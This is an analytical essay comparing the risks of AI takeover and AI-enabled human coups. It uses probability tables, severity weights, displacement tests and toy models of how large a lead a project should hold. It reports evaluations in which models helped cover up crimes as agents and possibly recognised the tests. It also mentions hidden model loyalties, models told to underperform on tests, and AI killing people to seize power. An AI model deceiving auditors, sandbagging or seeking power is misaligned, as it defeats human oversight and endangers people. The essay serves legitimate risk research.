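Suppose alignment research lowers the probability of misalignment from 0.30 to 0.20 and changes nothing else. M and K are still independent, as in the original table, and the probability of concentrated access stays at 0.40.

| State | Probability before | Probability after | AI takeover after | Human takeover after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M and K | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.048 | 0.004 |
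| M only | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.036 | 0 |
| K only | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0 | 0.096 |
| Neither | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0 | 0.024 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.084 | 0.124 |

The probability of AI takeover falls from 12.6 to 8.4 percent, but the probability of human takeover rises from 11.1 to 12.4 percent. The total falls from 23.7 to 20.8 percent, a reduction of 2.9 points. An analyst who studied only AI takeover would count a reduction of 4.2 points and miss that the rise in human takeover offsets almost a third of it.

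The loss comes from holding P(K) fixed while assuming that aligned worlds are more open to coups. Four percent of histories move from "M and K" to "K only", which raises their chance of a human takeover from 0.05 to 0.30 and adds 1.0 percentage point to the overall risk of one. Another 6 percent move from "M only" to "neither", which raises their chance from zero to 0.05 and adds 0.3 percentage points.

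The rise would still be 0.8 points if misaligned AI were as useful to plotters as aligned AI, because the outcomes are exclusive and fewer AI takeovers leave more histories in which humans could take over. The remaining 0.5 points come from the assumption that misaligned AI is a poor tool for a coup.

Fear of misalignment might also deter plotters, and better alignment would remove that deterrent. Filan suggested that a company head who was 95 percent sure of an AI's loyalty would still face a 5 percent chance of handing the world to the AI, a risk that someone with a comfortable life has little reason to take. Davidson was not convinced, since a company that has already decided to deploy the system has accepted much of that risk. He did agree that a plotter would probably have to push AI into the military faster than rival companies did, and that worry about misalignment would make some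 plotters hesitate.

The rise in the risk of human takeover disappears if concentrated access also becomes slightly less likely. With P(M) at 0.20, lowering P(K) from 0.40 to about 0.34 keeps the risk at 11.1 percent. The rise also disappears if aligned AI sometimes refuses to help the plotters. The next table keeps P(K) at 0.40 and varies the plotters' chance of success when they control aligned AI.

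| Case | AI takeover | Human takeover | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the research, P(M) = 0.30 | 12.6% | 11.1% | 23.7% |
| P(M) = 0.20, AI obeys its operators (chance 0.30) | 8.4% | 12.4% | 20.8% |
| P(M) = 0.20, AI often refuses (chance 0.15) | 8.4% | 7.6% | 16.0% |
| P(M) = 0.20, AI nearly always refuses (chance 0.05) | 8.4% | 4.4% | 12.8% |

The break-even chance is about 0.26, so refusals must defeat roughly one in seven of the coups that would otherwise succeed. If they defeat more, alignment research lowers both risks. In the last row, refusals reduce risk by 8.0 points, far more than the fall in P(M), though the table doesn't count any harm from AI that nobody can correct.

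In this example, even purely obedient AI lowers the expected loss unless human takeover is more than about 3.2 times as bad as AI takeover. The loss falls by 4.2 − 1.3w points, where w is the severity weight on human takeover.

### Do current models refuse?

In March 2026 Hall, in *The Dictatorship Eval*, tested five leading models on 138 requests based on the methods of past authoritarians, such as identifying protest organisers or planting disinformation. When the requests were blunt, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 always resisted, and Gemini 3.1 Pro usually did. Grok 4 complied with half of them and DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80 percent. When Hall instead asked for routine changes to software whose code made its authoritarian purpose plain, all five models complied with nearly everything. GPT-5.4, for example, fixed a bug in a social credit database without comment.

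That result matters for coups because plotters would split the work into many tasks, most of which look ordinary, so a model that refuses to plan a repression system may still maintain one.

Developers can train for this. Anthropic has used Hall's test to train and evaluate its models, and Hall's newsletter, Free Systems, reported that Claude Opus 4.8 had improved. Hall now wants new scenarios that stay secret, since a model's score on questions it has trained on is weak evidence of how it would respond to a real plot. An undated blog post, Live in the Future's *The Alignment Tax*, reports results for 20 models, in which Claude Fable 5 refused 91 percent of requests and Llama 4 Maverick refused none. If the figures are right, refusal rates vary widely between models, and plotters would choose a compliant one.

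Most of the 24 American and Chinese models tested in *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) were much less resistant. They refused 3.1 percent of requests in which the user would gain power, 14.5 percent of those in which someone else would lose it, and 23.6 percent of those in which the user would take it from someone else. They refused power grabs more often when a whole society would lose out (41.3 percent) than when one person would (13.8 percent), so refusal depends partly on the stakes. The odds of refusal roughly doubled when the user claimed to be an AI agent. A model's tendency to refuse therefore affects the risk of both human and AI takeover, although an AI agent could avoid the higher refusal rate by posing as a human.

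These figures are hard to compare with Hall's. Martorell and colleagues left out illegal or harmful methods, so agreeing to help was often reasonable. They also sent each request only once, with the models' reasoning switched off. In a preliminary check of eight models, switching reasoning on lowered refusal further.

Operators can also change how a model behaves. *AuAu* (Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich, 2026) found that a simple authoritarian system prompt, the standing instructions an operator gives a model, made 15 of 17 models promote more authoritarian views. In *I must delete the evidence* (2026), 16 models acted as agents for a company that wanted to suppress evidence of crimes. Most helped, often reasoning explicitly that they were covering up a crime. Four models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, behaved properly throughout, but they may have been trained on similar scenarios or recognised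 the test.

None of these experiments involved the people best placed to stage a coup. Users get the finished model, but a developer's staff can retrain it or work with a "helpful-only" version that does not refuse requests. In the discussion of the coup report, one participant asked why companies create such versions, and another agreed that companies could train models for internal work without making them helpful-only. Hall warns that his own test has the same limitation, because a company leader who could alter the model at will would have a great deal of power that no conversation with the public version would reveal.

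## How bad each takeover would be, and whether one displaces the other

In the worked table, alignment research that leaves AI obedient still lowers the expected loss unless the severity weight w is above about 3.2. So far w has been a free parameter, and people who have tried to estimate it disagree even about whether it is above 1. Some of those who think it is far below 1 add that stopping a human takeover could do harm, because the human takeover might have prevented an AI takeover.

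### What the weight compares

Severity here means the value lost compared with a future in which nobody takes over. If V₀ is the value of that future, V_H its value after a human takeover and V_A its value after an AI takeover, then

w = (V₀ − V_H) / (V₀ − V_A)

If V₀ is 1, and an AI takeover destroys everything of value while a human takeover destroys a tenth of it, w is 0.1. If an AI takeover instead leaves 40 percent of the value and a human takeover leaves 25 percent, w is 0.75/0.60, or 1.25. Someone can therefore reach a high w by thinking fairly well of AI rulers, even if they don't think especially badly of human ones.

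The weight w can also exceed 1 when an AI takeover destroys everything, if some human rulers would create a future worse than an empty one. Because w is an average, even a small chance of such a future matters. Suppose 19 out of 20 human takeovers lose a tenth of the future's value, and the twentieth causes so much deliberate suffering that the loss is three times the whole value. The average loss is 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 3 = 0.245, more than double the loss in the typical case.

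The comparison also depends on V₀, the value of the future without a takeover. Suppose the future is worth 0.5 after a human takeover and 0.2 after an AI takeover. If V₀ is 1, w is about 0.63. If V₀ is 0.7, because ordinary politics also wastes a good deal of value, w is 0.4.

### Davidson's case that human takeover might be worse

Davidson argued in a January 2025 essay, which Forethought later published in revised form, that w might be above 1. He starts by comparing an ordinary human with an ordinary future AI system, neither of which has seized power, and expects the AI to come closer to human moral standards.

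Davidson's reason is that humans and AI systems are trained differently. Evolution rewarded people for being selfish whenever they could get away with it, and people still often profit from selfishness during their own lives, though culture has become better at punishing it. Developers choose what to reward in an AI system. They can also watch it constantly and monitor some of its thinking, which no parent or teacher can do with a child. Davidson admits that developers may accidentally reward very capable systems for tricking them into overrating the work, but he thinks they would still have far more control than evolution did.

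He is less comfortable with where training is heading. Developers taught the chatbots he had in mind mainly to be helpful, honest and harmless, but he expects future systems to learn mostly in automated environments, such as games and programming tasks, that reward success. This could give them drives like making progress every minute, using resources well and avoiding anything the task doesn't require. An AI with mostly those drives might fill the future with something that has almost no value to people. Davidson expects the mix of training to vary by industry, with more training in kindness for AI in counselling or education than in logistics or engineering.

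He suggests training a programming system inside a virtual company, where it deals with colleagues and customers and evaluators sometimes check how it behaved as well as whether it finished the job. This might make an AI takeover both less likely and less bad. Making an AI takeover less bad would also raise w, which measures how bad a human takeover would be relative to an AI takeover.

Commenters on the essay looked for evidence that AI systems are nicer than people, and one collected experiments with economic games. In the prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other, GPT-3.5 cooperated about 65 percent of the time and human players about 37 percent. In another experiment, groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents learned to cooperate over several generations, while groups of GPT-4o agents came to betray one another. The commenter pointed out that the models had nothing at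 stake, which made it easy for them to be generous. These models are now old, and none of them could have seized power, so the results offer only weak support for Davidson's starting point.

### Conditioning on a takeover

Davidson compares an AI system that would seize power with a person who would, since the average AI system and the average person don't take over the world. He thinks this makes both look worse.

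He draws two bell curves for how good the values of AI systems and humans might be. The AI curve has a higher average, but it is also wider, because people know much less about the values of future AI than about the spread of human values. A vertical line marks how bad an agent's values must be for it to seize power. The AI curve extends further to the left of this line, so the AI systems that take over could have worse values on average than the humans who do, even though AI systems in general have better values.

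Suppose, using invented numbers, that humans score 0 on average with a standard deviation of 1, and AI systems score 1 on average with a standard deviation of 2. If every human and AI system scoring below −1 seizes power, that is about 16 percent of each group. Those humans score −1.5 on average, and those AI systems score −2.1.

Davidson doesn't think the line is quite the right picture, since almost any agent that cares only about outcomes has a reason to want control. Whether it acts on that reason depends more on its respect for the law, other people's property and their freedom. An AI takeover would therefore mainly be evidence that developers had failed to make the system accept correction. They might still have partly succeeded in giving it decent values, especially if obedience turns out to be harder to instil than kindness. In the invented example, if the least cooperative 16 percent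 of each group seize power and the correlation between cooperativeness and good values is 0.5, the average AI that takes over scores −0.5 and the average human who does so scores −0.8.

Takeover could also select for bad traits more strongly in people than in AI. Davidson expects a person who seizes the world to be self-obsessed and to have "dark triad" traits (narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy). If only about the worst 2 percent of people would do this, their average score is −2.4.

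| Which agents seize power | Average AI score | Average human score |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone (no selection) | 1.0 | 0 |
| The worst 16 percent of each | −2.1 | −1.5 |
| The worst 16 percent of AI systems and the worst 2 percent of humans | −2.1 | −2.4 |
| The least cooperative 16 percent of each, correlation 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.8 |

The answer to which takeover would be worse reverses twice, although the two curves stay the same. It depends on how strongly taking over selects for bad values among AI systems and among people, and nobody has measured either.

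Davidson adds several considerations that don't fit on the curves. Dark-triad people often treat others badly to get ahead, and a ruler with total control and extraordinary wealth would have less need to do that. But people can be sadistic or vengeful, which he thinks is less likely in AI, even AI with strange goals.

Davidson gives a lot of weight to competence. An AI system capable of taking over would have to be extremely intelligent, and he expects it to avoid enormous mistakes that a human ruler might make, such as mishandling a rival's threats or failing to contain a technology that could wreck civilisation. He grants that a human who followed AI advice could do just as well, so the competence argument depends on whether the ruler would listen. Overall, he leans towards thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one, though his title claims only that it might be.

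### Replies to Davidson

One reply is that AI might want things that have no value for people at all. Davidson doubts this. He thinks the world divides naturally into concepts that both humans and AI systems learn, and he expects developers to try hard to point AI towards the good ones. AI values might shift as AI learns more about the world, but human values have shifted in the same way; a thousand years ago, for example, people might have said that only God was good.

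A commenter objected that the history of machine learning supports the opposite view, since networks that learn by trial and error often end up pursuing goals different from the ones their trainers wanted. An AI system could also understand human values without adopting them. Davidson's argument requires that AI systems adopt human values, but the evidence he mentions about shared concepts bears mostly on whether they would understand them.

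Another commenter thought that Davidson was right if alignment is easy and wrong if it is hard. Difficulty affects both how likely an AI takeover is and how bad the AI's values would be, so the loss in each case has to be weighted by the probability of takeover in that case. Suppose that alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard, that AI takeover has a probability of 5 percent in the easy case and 20 percent in the hard case, and that it destroys 40 percent of the future's value in the easy case and all of it in the hard case. Four-fifths of AI takeovers would then happen in the hard case, so the average loss in an AI takeover would be 88 percent, compared with 70 percent if the two cases were weighted equally. If a human takeover always destroyed half the value, w would be 0.57 rather than 0.71.

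People also know much more about human values, and most humans want familiar things such as love, games and friendship. Sharmake, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes further and thinks this mostly removes the danger from power concentration, even if humanity is as careless as possible. Most people get less and less out of additional goods for their own exclusive use, so a ruler of the world would soon have everything they could personally enjoy and would give up very little by leaving everyone else well off.

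The argument is stronger against greed than against other motives. A ruler who wants to be worshipped, to punish enemies or to impose a religion needs other people to live in a certain way, and abundance does not make that wish easier to satisfy. Evidence about most people is also limited evidence about the few who would seize power. However, one commenter suggested that a takeover with AI might reward technical foresight more than political scheming, so the winner might be less ruthless than past dictators. If so, the worst-2-percent row in the table is too pessimistic about human takeovers.

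The reply that gives the lowest w is that an AI takeover could cause human extinction. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* lists reasons to expect deaths, including that killing many people, or everyone, could help AI systems take or keep power, and that failed attempts might also kill many. A human ruler would probably want some of humanity to survive. For someone who cares mainly about people alive today, this difference could outweigh any difference in how well the rulers would use the distant future.

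Even if the species survives, most people might not. A commenter on the coup report feared that people outside the country that controlled the AI might not survive in the long run, citing how little empathy the rich world has for countries suffering war or famine. Davidson also notes that some humans don't mind extinction as such, including "successionists", who would accept AI as humanity's replacement.

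In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett considers it largely arbitrary, from an impartial moral point of view, to prefer human values to AI values, because he also strongly disagrees with many humans and still respects their autonomy. He is willing to give AI systems with different values some control of the future, within the law, much as people do with their children. This doesn't amount to welcoming an AI takeover, which by definition leaves people no say, but it removes one reason for treating a takeover as a total loss.

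The right weight, w, also depends on the decision it informs. A commenter argued that the relevant worlds for alignment research are those where developers only just solve alignment or only just fail. AI systems in the near-failures are more likely to have kept some human values than AI systems in general. An AI takeover that a little more research would have prevented might therefore be milder than average, and w should be higher for decisions about alignment research than for the total.

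None of this narrows w much. In the worked table with independent causes, human takeover accounts for about 8 percent of the expected loss if w is 0.1 and about 64 percent if w is 2.

### The displacement argument

In a footnote to his announcement of Forethought's coup report, Davidson wrote that the case for working on AI-enabled coups is strong even if human takeover is only a tenth as bad as AI takeover, because so few people work on the problem. This sentence drew an objection when the announcement was posted on LessWrong.

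The commenter interpreted "a tenth as bad" to mean that a human takeover would lose 10 percent of the future's value and an AI takeover would lose all of it. If a human takeover ends the race between AI developers, and that race causes most of the risk of AI takeover, then a human takeover replaces a chance of losing everything with the certainty of losing a tenth. Anyone who puts the chance of AI takeover above 10 percent should then welcome a higher chance of human takeover and expect preventing coups to do harm.

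The commenter said this threshold assumes that a human takeover displaces AI takeovers and takeover-free futures in proportion to how likely they are. In the worked table, 88.9 percent of histories have no human takeover, and 12.6 percent of all histories end in AI takeover. Under the commenter's assumption, the displacement share d, which is the share of prevented human takeovers that would have become AI takeovers instead, would be 12.6 / 88.9, or 14.2 percent. This is larger than 0.1, so the commenter's conclusion would hold in the table at w = 0.1.

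### A test for preventing a coup

Whether preventing a successful coup helps depends on three quantities: w, d, and the risk r that an AI takeover happens anyway after the coup. If the coup succeeds, then with probability r AI systems later take over, at a loss of 1. With probability 1 − r the human ruler stays in power, at a loss of w. The expected loss is r + (1 − r)w, which is the same as w + r(1 − w). If someone prevents the coup, an AI takeover follows with probability d, again at a loss of 1, and otherwise there is no loss. Prevention therefore helps when

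w + r(1 − w) > d

If w = 0.1 and d = 0.2, preventing a coup reduces the expected loss only when r is above about 0.11. If the coup removes all risk of AI takeover, r = 0 and the left side is 0.1, so each prevented coup adds 0.1 to the expected loss. If r = 0.15, the left side is 0.1 + 0.15 × 0.9 = 0.235, so prevention helps.

Equivalently, preventing the coup helps when w > (d − r)/(1 − r). If the coup leaves the risk of AI takeover unchanged, r equals d and the right side is zero, so prevention helps however mild human rule would be. The displacement argument needs a coup to make AI takeover substantially less likely, and a high risk of AI takeover is not enough on its own.

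Davidson's point about neglect doesn't settle this, because neglect changes the size of prevention's effect but not its sign. If few people work on a problem, each additional person probably achieves more, which can make up for a low w. But if preventing a coup does harm, each additional person in a neglected field can do more harm.

The test leaves out the possibility that another group seizes power after the first one fails. If this happens with probability h and the second takeover lasts, the loss after prevention is d + hw. With w = 0.1, d = 0.2, r = 0.15 and h = 0.3, the loss is 0.235 if the coup goes ahead and 0.23 if someone prevents it, so prevention reduces the loss by only 0.005.

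### What a successful coup says about alignment

Finnveden called the objection a good point but disputed the assumption of proportional displacement. He takes a successful coup as favorable evidence about alignment, so he thinks an AI takeover would have been unlikely even without the coup, and that successful coups mostly displace futures with neither kind of takeover.

In the worked table, lasting human takeovers have a probability of 0.111, of which 0.006 comes from cases where the AI is misaligned. The probability of misalignment given a human takeover is therefore 5.4 percent, compared with a prior of 30 percent. If someone blocks the coup but the small group keeps control of the AI, about 60 percent of the misaligned cases become AI takeovers. That makes d about 3 percent, far below the 14.2 percent implied by proportional displacement.

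When misalignment and concentrated access are correlated, the probability of misalignment given a human takeover is 7.8 percent and d is a little under 5 percent. Both are below the 0.1 weight in Davidson's footnote, so preventing coups helps even at that weight. Displacement reduces the benefit by about a third in the independent table and by almost half in the correlated one. Finnveden therefore warned that anyone who thinks human takeover is only a tenth as bad as AI takeover has to be careful about how each measure against coups affects AI takeover.

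Another participant doubted that a coup would leave so little risk of AI takeover, because the international race would continue and misaligned AI might only be using the new ruler. Finnveden replied that AI able to overthrow a government would already be very capable. If the country also had a large lead, he argued, its new ruler could probably end the international race and, having just seized power at home, would probably be willing to. He conceded that this argument doesn't hold if the race is very close.

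These objections raise r, but the possibility that AI is only using the ruler also raises d, because it makes a coup weaker evidence of alignment. The table doesn't show this because it counts only takeovers that last. If AI systems eventually overthrew 15 percent of successful coup leaders, the 11.1 percent of histories with lasting human rule would be the remaining 85 percent of a larger group, which makes up 13.1 percent of all histories. About a fifth of that group would have misaligned AI, and d would be about 12 percent. This is four times the earlier figure, but r is now 15 percent, so the coup still makes AI takeover more likely than blocking it would, and preventing the coup helps at any w.

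The correlated table already accounts for the same participant's other objection, that a world vulnerable to coups has probably neglected alignment. Including this correlation raises d by less than two percentage points.

### What would make displacement large

For d to be large while r stays small, much of the AI that serves successful plotters must be misaligned or have misaligned successors, and the coup must still prevent an AI takeover. This might happen in several ways.

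Misalignment might be very common. Raising P(M) to 0.60 in the independent table, with everything else fixed, raises d from about 3 percent to 10 percent. Above that point, preventing coups does harm if w = 0.1 and r = 0. The probability of AI takeover is then about 25 percent, so even a reader who accepts the commenter's low weight would need to think AI takeover considerably more likely than the commenter's 10 percent threshold before concluding that preventing coups does harm.

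Misaligned AI might also be as useful to plotters as aligned AI. If the chance of a human takeover with both causes present is 0.30 instead of 0.05, about a quarter of human takeovers involve misaligned AI, and d rises to about 15 percent, or to 20 percent if the causes are correlated. The weak point in this case is r. AI systems that would have seized power after a failed coup would have to accept serving the ruler after a successful one, and it is hard to see why they would, unless the ruler finds the misalignment in time and can correct it.

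A third possibility is that the coup happens early, with AI that is obedient but much weaker than its successors. Its obedience would be weak evidence about whether those successors will be aligned. If someone blocks the coup, the race continues and developers build the successors in a hurry. If the coup succeeds in the leading country or worldwide, the ruler might slow AI development. In that case d could be close to one's estimate of the risk of AI takeover in an ongoing race, which for pessimists is 50 percent or more. This seems to be the most plausible version of the displacement argument, but the worked table can't represent it because it treats misalignment as a single fact that holds for the whole history.

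The ruler would have to want to slow down, though. A ruler who still faces foreign rivals has the same reasons to hurry as before, and few people left who can object. A ruler without rivals might also press on, out of impatience or because the AI systems advise it.

The smallest w at which prevention helps is as follows in each case.

| Case | d | r | Prevention helps if w is above |
|---|---|---|---|
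| Worked table, independent causes | 0.03 | 0 | 0.03 |
| Worked table, correlated causes | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Proportional displacement | 0.14 | 0 | 0.14 |
| Misaligned AI as useful to plotters as aligned AI | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Early coup that ends a race with a 50 percent risk | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| The same, but a quarter of such coups still end in AI takeover | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.33 |

If w is around 1 or higher, as Davidson thinks, preventing coups isn't harmful in any of these cases. The displacement argument matters to people who think w is low and the risk of AI takeover is high, as many people who work on misalignment do.

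### Attempts as well as successes

The test covers only coups that would have succeeded, while measures against coups also stop attempts that would have failed, including those in which the plotters lose control of their AI. A participant who defended the footnote accepted that it assumed no effect on AI takeover, but argued that stopping human power grabs usually reduces that risk too. The participant reasoned that plotters would weaken safeguards against misaligned AI, and that the prospect of seizing power would intensify the race. Fewer openings for power grabs would also make it harder for misaligned AI to gain influence by helping ambitious people, a method the participant compared to that of the conquistadors in the Americas.

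The worked table represents attempts through concentrated access, which doubles the chance that misaligned AI takes over, from 0.30 to 0.60. Eliminating concentrated access lowers AI takeover from 12.6 to 9.0 percent and human takeover from 11.1 to 3.5 percent. This reduces the expected loss by 3.6 + 7.6w percentage points, where w is the harm of human takeover relative to AI takeover, so it helps even if human takeover does no harm.

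The doubling is an assumption. Someone who accepts the displacement argument, and so thinks a small group with unchecked control would restrain misaligned AI better than several competing companies could, would replace the 0.60 with a figure below 0.30. At w = 0.1, eliminating concentrated access does net harm if that figure is below about 0.24. At w = 1, it never does net harm, because even if the group prevented every AI takeover, removing the group would add only 3.6 points of AI takeover risk while avoiding 7.6 points of human takeover risk.

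## Takeoff speed and lead size as shared causes

Whether a small group with unchecked control would restrain misaligned AI better than several competing companies depends partly on how much time the group has. A group far ahead of its rivals can stop and check its systems, which a group barely ahead probably can't do. But the same lead gives the group power over everyone else. A larger lead therefore tends to reduce misalignment (M) and increase concentrated access (K), while takeoff speed tends to move both in the same direction.

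This helps determine whether M and K tend to occur together, which the worked table left open. The correlation will be positive if possible futures differ mainly in takeoff speed, because fast takeoffs make both more likely, and negative if they differ mainly in lead size. People who disagree about the sign may be thinking of different sources of variation.

### Fast takeoff raises both risks

Alignment researchers test a system, find a fault, change the training and test again. In a fast takeoff they get fewer rounds before the next generation of systems arrives, and a method that worked on one generation may fail on a much more capable one. A fast takeoff also gives legislatures, courts and armies less time to write rules for military AI or to notice that one person's orders now override everyone else's.

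Forethought's coup report also argues that a fast takeoff would increase the advantage insiders gain from using models before release. Companies use new models internally for months before releasing them. Anthropic, for example, developed Claude 3.5 Sonnet between January and March 2024 and released it in June. At ordinary speed, such a delay gives insiders a modest advantage. But Davidson put a 40 percent chance on software improvements alone delivering three years' worth of progress, about the time between GPT-2 and ChatGPT, in the first four months after AI fully automates AI research. In that case, a four-month delay would leave the public and outside auditors three years' worth of progress behind insiders, and auditors with much weaker AI might miss a model's secret loyalty.

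Automation also shrinks the group of people with access to the best models. Human researchers need that access to do their jobs, so once AI does those jobs, perhaps only a few executives will keep it. Those executives could also hide how good the models are, for instance by telling a loyal model to underperform on tests.

To see how a common cause affects the worked table, suppose takeoff is equally likely to be fast or slow, and M and K are independent within each case. The probabilities below are invented, and they average to the original 0.30 and 0.40.

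| Takeoff | P(M) | P(K) | AI takeover | Human takeover | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.40 | 0.55 | 18.6% | 12.4% | 31.0% |
| Slow | 0.20 | 0.25 | 7.5% | 9.3% | 16.8% |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.40 | 13.1% | 10.8% | 23.9% |

The average total is almost the same as the 23.7 percent in the original table, but a forecaster should respond differently to new evidence. Someone who becomes certain that takeoff will be fast should raise the total by about 7 points, roughly 5.5 of them for AI takeover and 1.5 for human takeover. Human takeover rises less because misalignment also becomes more likely.

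### A lead buys time and power

A project with an eight-month lead can spend those eight months on safety without falling behind.

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a work-in-progress note, argues that the first project to build AGI might become a de facto world government if a large enough intelligence explosion follows, a period in which AI improves AI very quickly. Whether this happens depends on the explosion's speed, scale and concentration. Speed is how fast capabilities improve. Scale is how long the rapid progress lasts, and so how capable the final systems are. Concentration is how far the project can proceed without outsiders such as chip suppliers. If all three were high, the project might automate nearly the whole economy, disarm other militaries without bloodshed and stop anyone else from building superintelligence.

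Outsiders could still intervene. A government has far more force than a company and can watch, threaten or take over the company. No domestic body has that power over a state project, though other countries could threaten war or withhold parts that chipmaking depends on. A given lead is therefore more dangerous when a state holds it, and the checks on a company work only if its government notices in time.

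The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein have turned the question of when a lead is decisive into an inequality. They consider two power-seeking AGIs, the second of which begins its development some time after the first (the lag). The first wins outright if

attack time < lag + defence time

where attack time and defence time are how long the two AGIs need to prepare an attack and a defence. If the lag averages 60 days, the attack 6 and the defence 3, a single winner is almost certain. If the lag is 15 days and the attack takes 30, the chance is about 0.3 percent. The unit doesn't matter, only the ratios.

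Takeoff time does not affect this inequality because the model gives both AGIs the same takeoff time, which delays them equally. This can be reconciled with Forethought's view that speed is central if a faster takeoff shortens the time needed to prepare an attack but leaves the lag in calendar months unchanged. If a new weapon takes five weeks to develop instead of five years, a half-year lead that might have been harmless may become decisive.

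### The best lead in a simple model

A toy formula can combine the two effects. Let L be the leading project's lead in months, and suppose the project spends all of it on safety. The numbers are invented and separate from those in the worked table.

R(L) = 0.3·exp(−L/6) + w·0.2·(1 − exp(−L/24))

The first term is the probability of AI takeover, which is 30 percent with no lead and halves for roughly every four months of lead. The second term is the probability of human takeover multiplied by the severity weight w. That probability is zero with no lead, reaches 10 percent at a lead of about 17 months and levels off at 20 percent.

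Lengthening the lead helps as long as each extra month removes more risk than it adds. The AI term falls by 0.05·exp(−L/6) per month, and the human term rises by (w/120)·exp(−L/24) per month. Setting these equal and collecting the exponentials gives exp(−L/8) = w/6, so the best lead is

L* = 8·ln(6/w)

With w = 1 this is 14.3 months, and the total at that point is 11.7 percent. With w = 0.1 it is 33 months, and with w = 2 it is 9 months.

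| Lead in months | AI takeover | Human takeover | Weighted total, w = 0.1 | Weighted total, w = 1 | Weighted total, w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0% | 0% | 30.0% | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| 7 | 9.3% | 5.1% | 9.8% | 14.4% | 19.5% |
| 14 | 2.9% | 8.8% | 3.8% | 11.7% | 20.6% |
| 33 | 0.1% | 14.9% | 1.6% | 15.1% | 30.0% |

Two people who agree on every number in the formula except w will therefore disagree about policy. Someone who thinks human rule would be a tenth as bad as AI rule will want the front-runner to be nearly three years ahead. Someone who thinks it would be twice as bad will consider a lead that long no better than no lead.

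The disagreement is smaller than it looks because w enters through a logarithm, so doubling it shortens the best lead by only about five and a half months. The curves are also fairly flat near their lowest points. If both people agreed on a 14-month lead, the first person's loss would be about 2.2 points above their own minimum and the second's about 1.4 points above theirs. Leads of every length do harm only if w is 6 or more.

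### Testing the assumptions

A leader does not have to use its lead to improve safety. Forethought lists other uses, such as buying more chips, lobbying for restrictions on competitors and sabotaging their training runs. Each would lengthen the lead without making the AI safer.

Let s be the share of the lead that goes to safety, so that the AI term becomes 0.3·exp(−sL/6). The first month of lead then removes 5s points of AI takeover risk and adds 0.83w points of weighted human takeover risk, so it lowers total risk only if s is greater than w/6. The leader must therefore spend more than a sixth of its lead on safety if w = 1, and more than a third if w = 2. If it spends half and w = 1, the lead that minimizes total risk grows to 26 months, and the minimum rises from 11.7 to 16.7 percent. The project needs more months to do the same amount of safety work, and people outside it are exposed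 to its power throughout.

A longer lead might also tempt its holder more than the formula allows for. Raising the ceiling on human takeover from 20 to 40 percent has the same effect as doubling w, because the formula only uses their product. So someone who thinks leaders are easily tempted and someone who thinks their rule would be terrible can recommend the same lead, and no one can tell from the recommendation alone which belief is behind it.

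The shape of the human term matters more than its size. In the formula, the first months of lead add the most danger. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's inequality, a lead adds almost no danger until it is long enough for an attack, and then it is decisive. If a human takeover is impossible with a lead under 12 months and the same curve starts from there, the best lead is 12 months for anyone with w above about 0.8, so people with w = 1 and w = 2 no longer disagree. The total risk at that lead is 4.1 percent. With a threshold, w would matter much less, and the useful research would be on where the threshold lies.

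A project that uses its whole lead for safety work has no lead left at the end, but during the months of the pause it alone holds the best systems, and the human term is meant to cover that period. If plotters need to keep their advantage for years to make a seizure of power last, the formula exaggerates the danger when a project does use up its lead.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's work suggests a different objection, that a long lead might not reduce the risk of AI takeover at all. They imagine that each new AGI has a 10 percent chance of sharing human values. A single winning AGI would then give a 10 percent chance of a good outcome, while in a large population about 10 percent of AGIs would be on humanity's side and might bargain on its behalf. They tentatively prefer many AGIs, though they accept that wars between them could kill human bystanders. Their argument treats the 10 percent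 as fixed, but a lead used well is supposed to raise it, so the disagreement depends on how much alignment research can be done in a few extra months.

A project can also lose its lead if thieves copy its model, and if this happens before it has done any safety work, its risk returns to 30 percent. When the probability of such a theft is q = 0.25 and w = 1, the lowest achievable risk rises from 11.7 to 16.3 percent. The best lead is still 14 months if q is the same for every lead, but q may be higher for bigger leads because they are more worth stealing. Forethought's note on world government warns that countries left outside a project that might come to rule them could steal its model weights, cut corners on safety in their own projects or attack it physically. In that case, one project's lead would make AI takeover more likely in other projects, which the formula doesn't count.

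The last test adds takeoff speed. Three years of progress in four months is nine times the normal rate. If an advantage also turns into power nine times as quickly, the 24 in the formula becomes 2.7. If AI speeds up safety research just as much, the 6 is also divided by nine. The best lead at w = 1 is then under seven weeks, and the lowest risk is still 11.7 percent. If safety research keeps its old pace, leads of up to about five months raise the total risk above 30 percent, peaking at 32 percent at two months, and only longer leads bring it down. A short lead in a fast takeoff can therefore lower or raise the total risk, depending on whether AI is as good at alignment research as it is at making AI more capable.

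### How large leads are now

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a capabilities index. On this index, American companies have built every frontier model since 2023, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

Other estimates are similar. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, estimated that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the leading American models, based on nine benchmarks, including two that developers could not have trained on. DeepSeek conceded a gap of three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, which thought the true gap might be widening because American firms use AI to speed up development of their next models. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported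 a possible gap of up to nine months and attributed it to export controls, immature Chinese chips and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger model's answers.

Stanford's 2026 AI Index, by contrast, called the gap "effectively closed". Business Today (2026) reported the figure behind this, a 2.7 percent lead for Anthropic's best model in March. The two kinds of estimate can differ because a small difference in scores can take months to close, while a large one can close in a week if a company releases a strong model.

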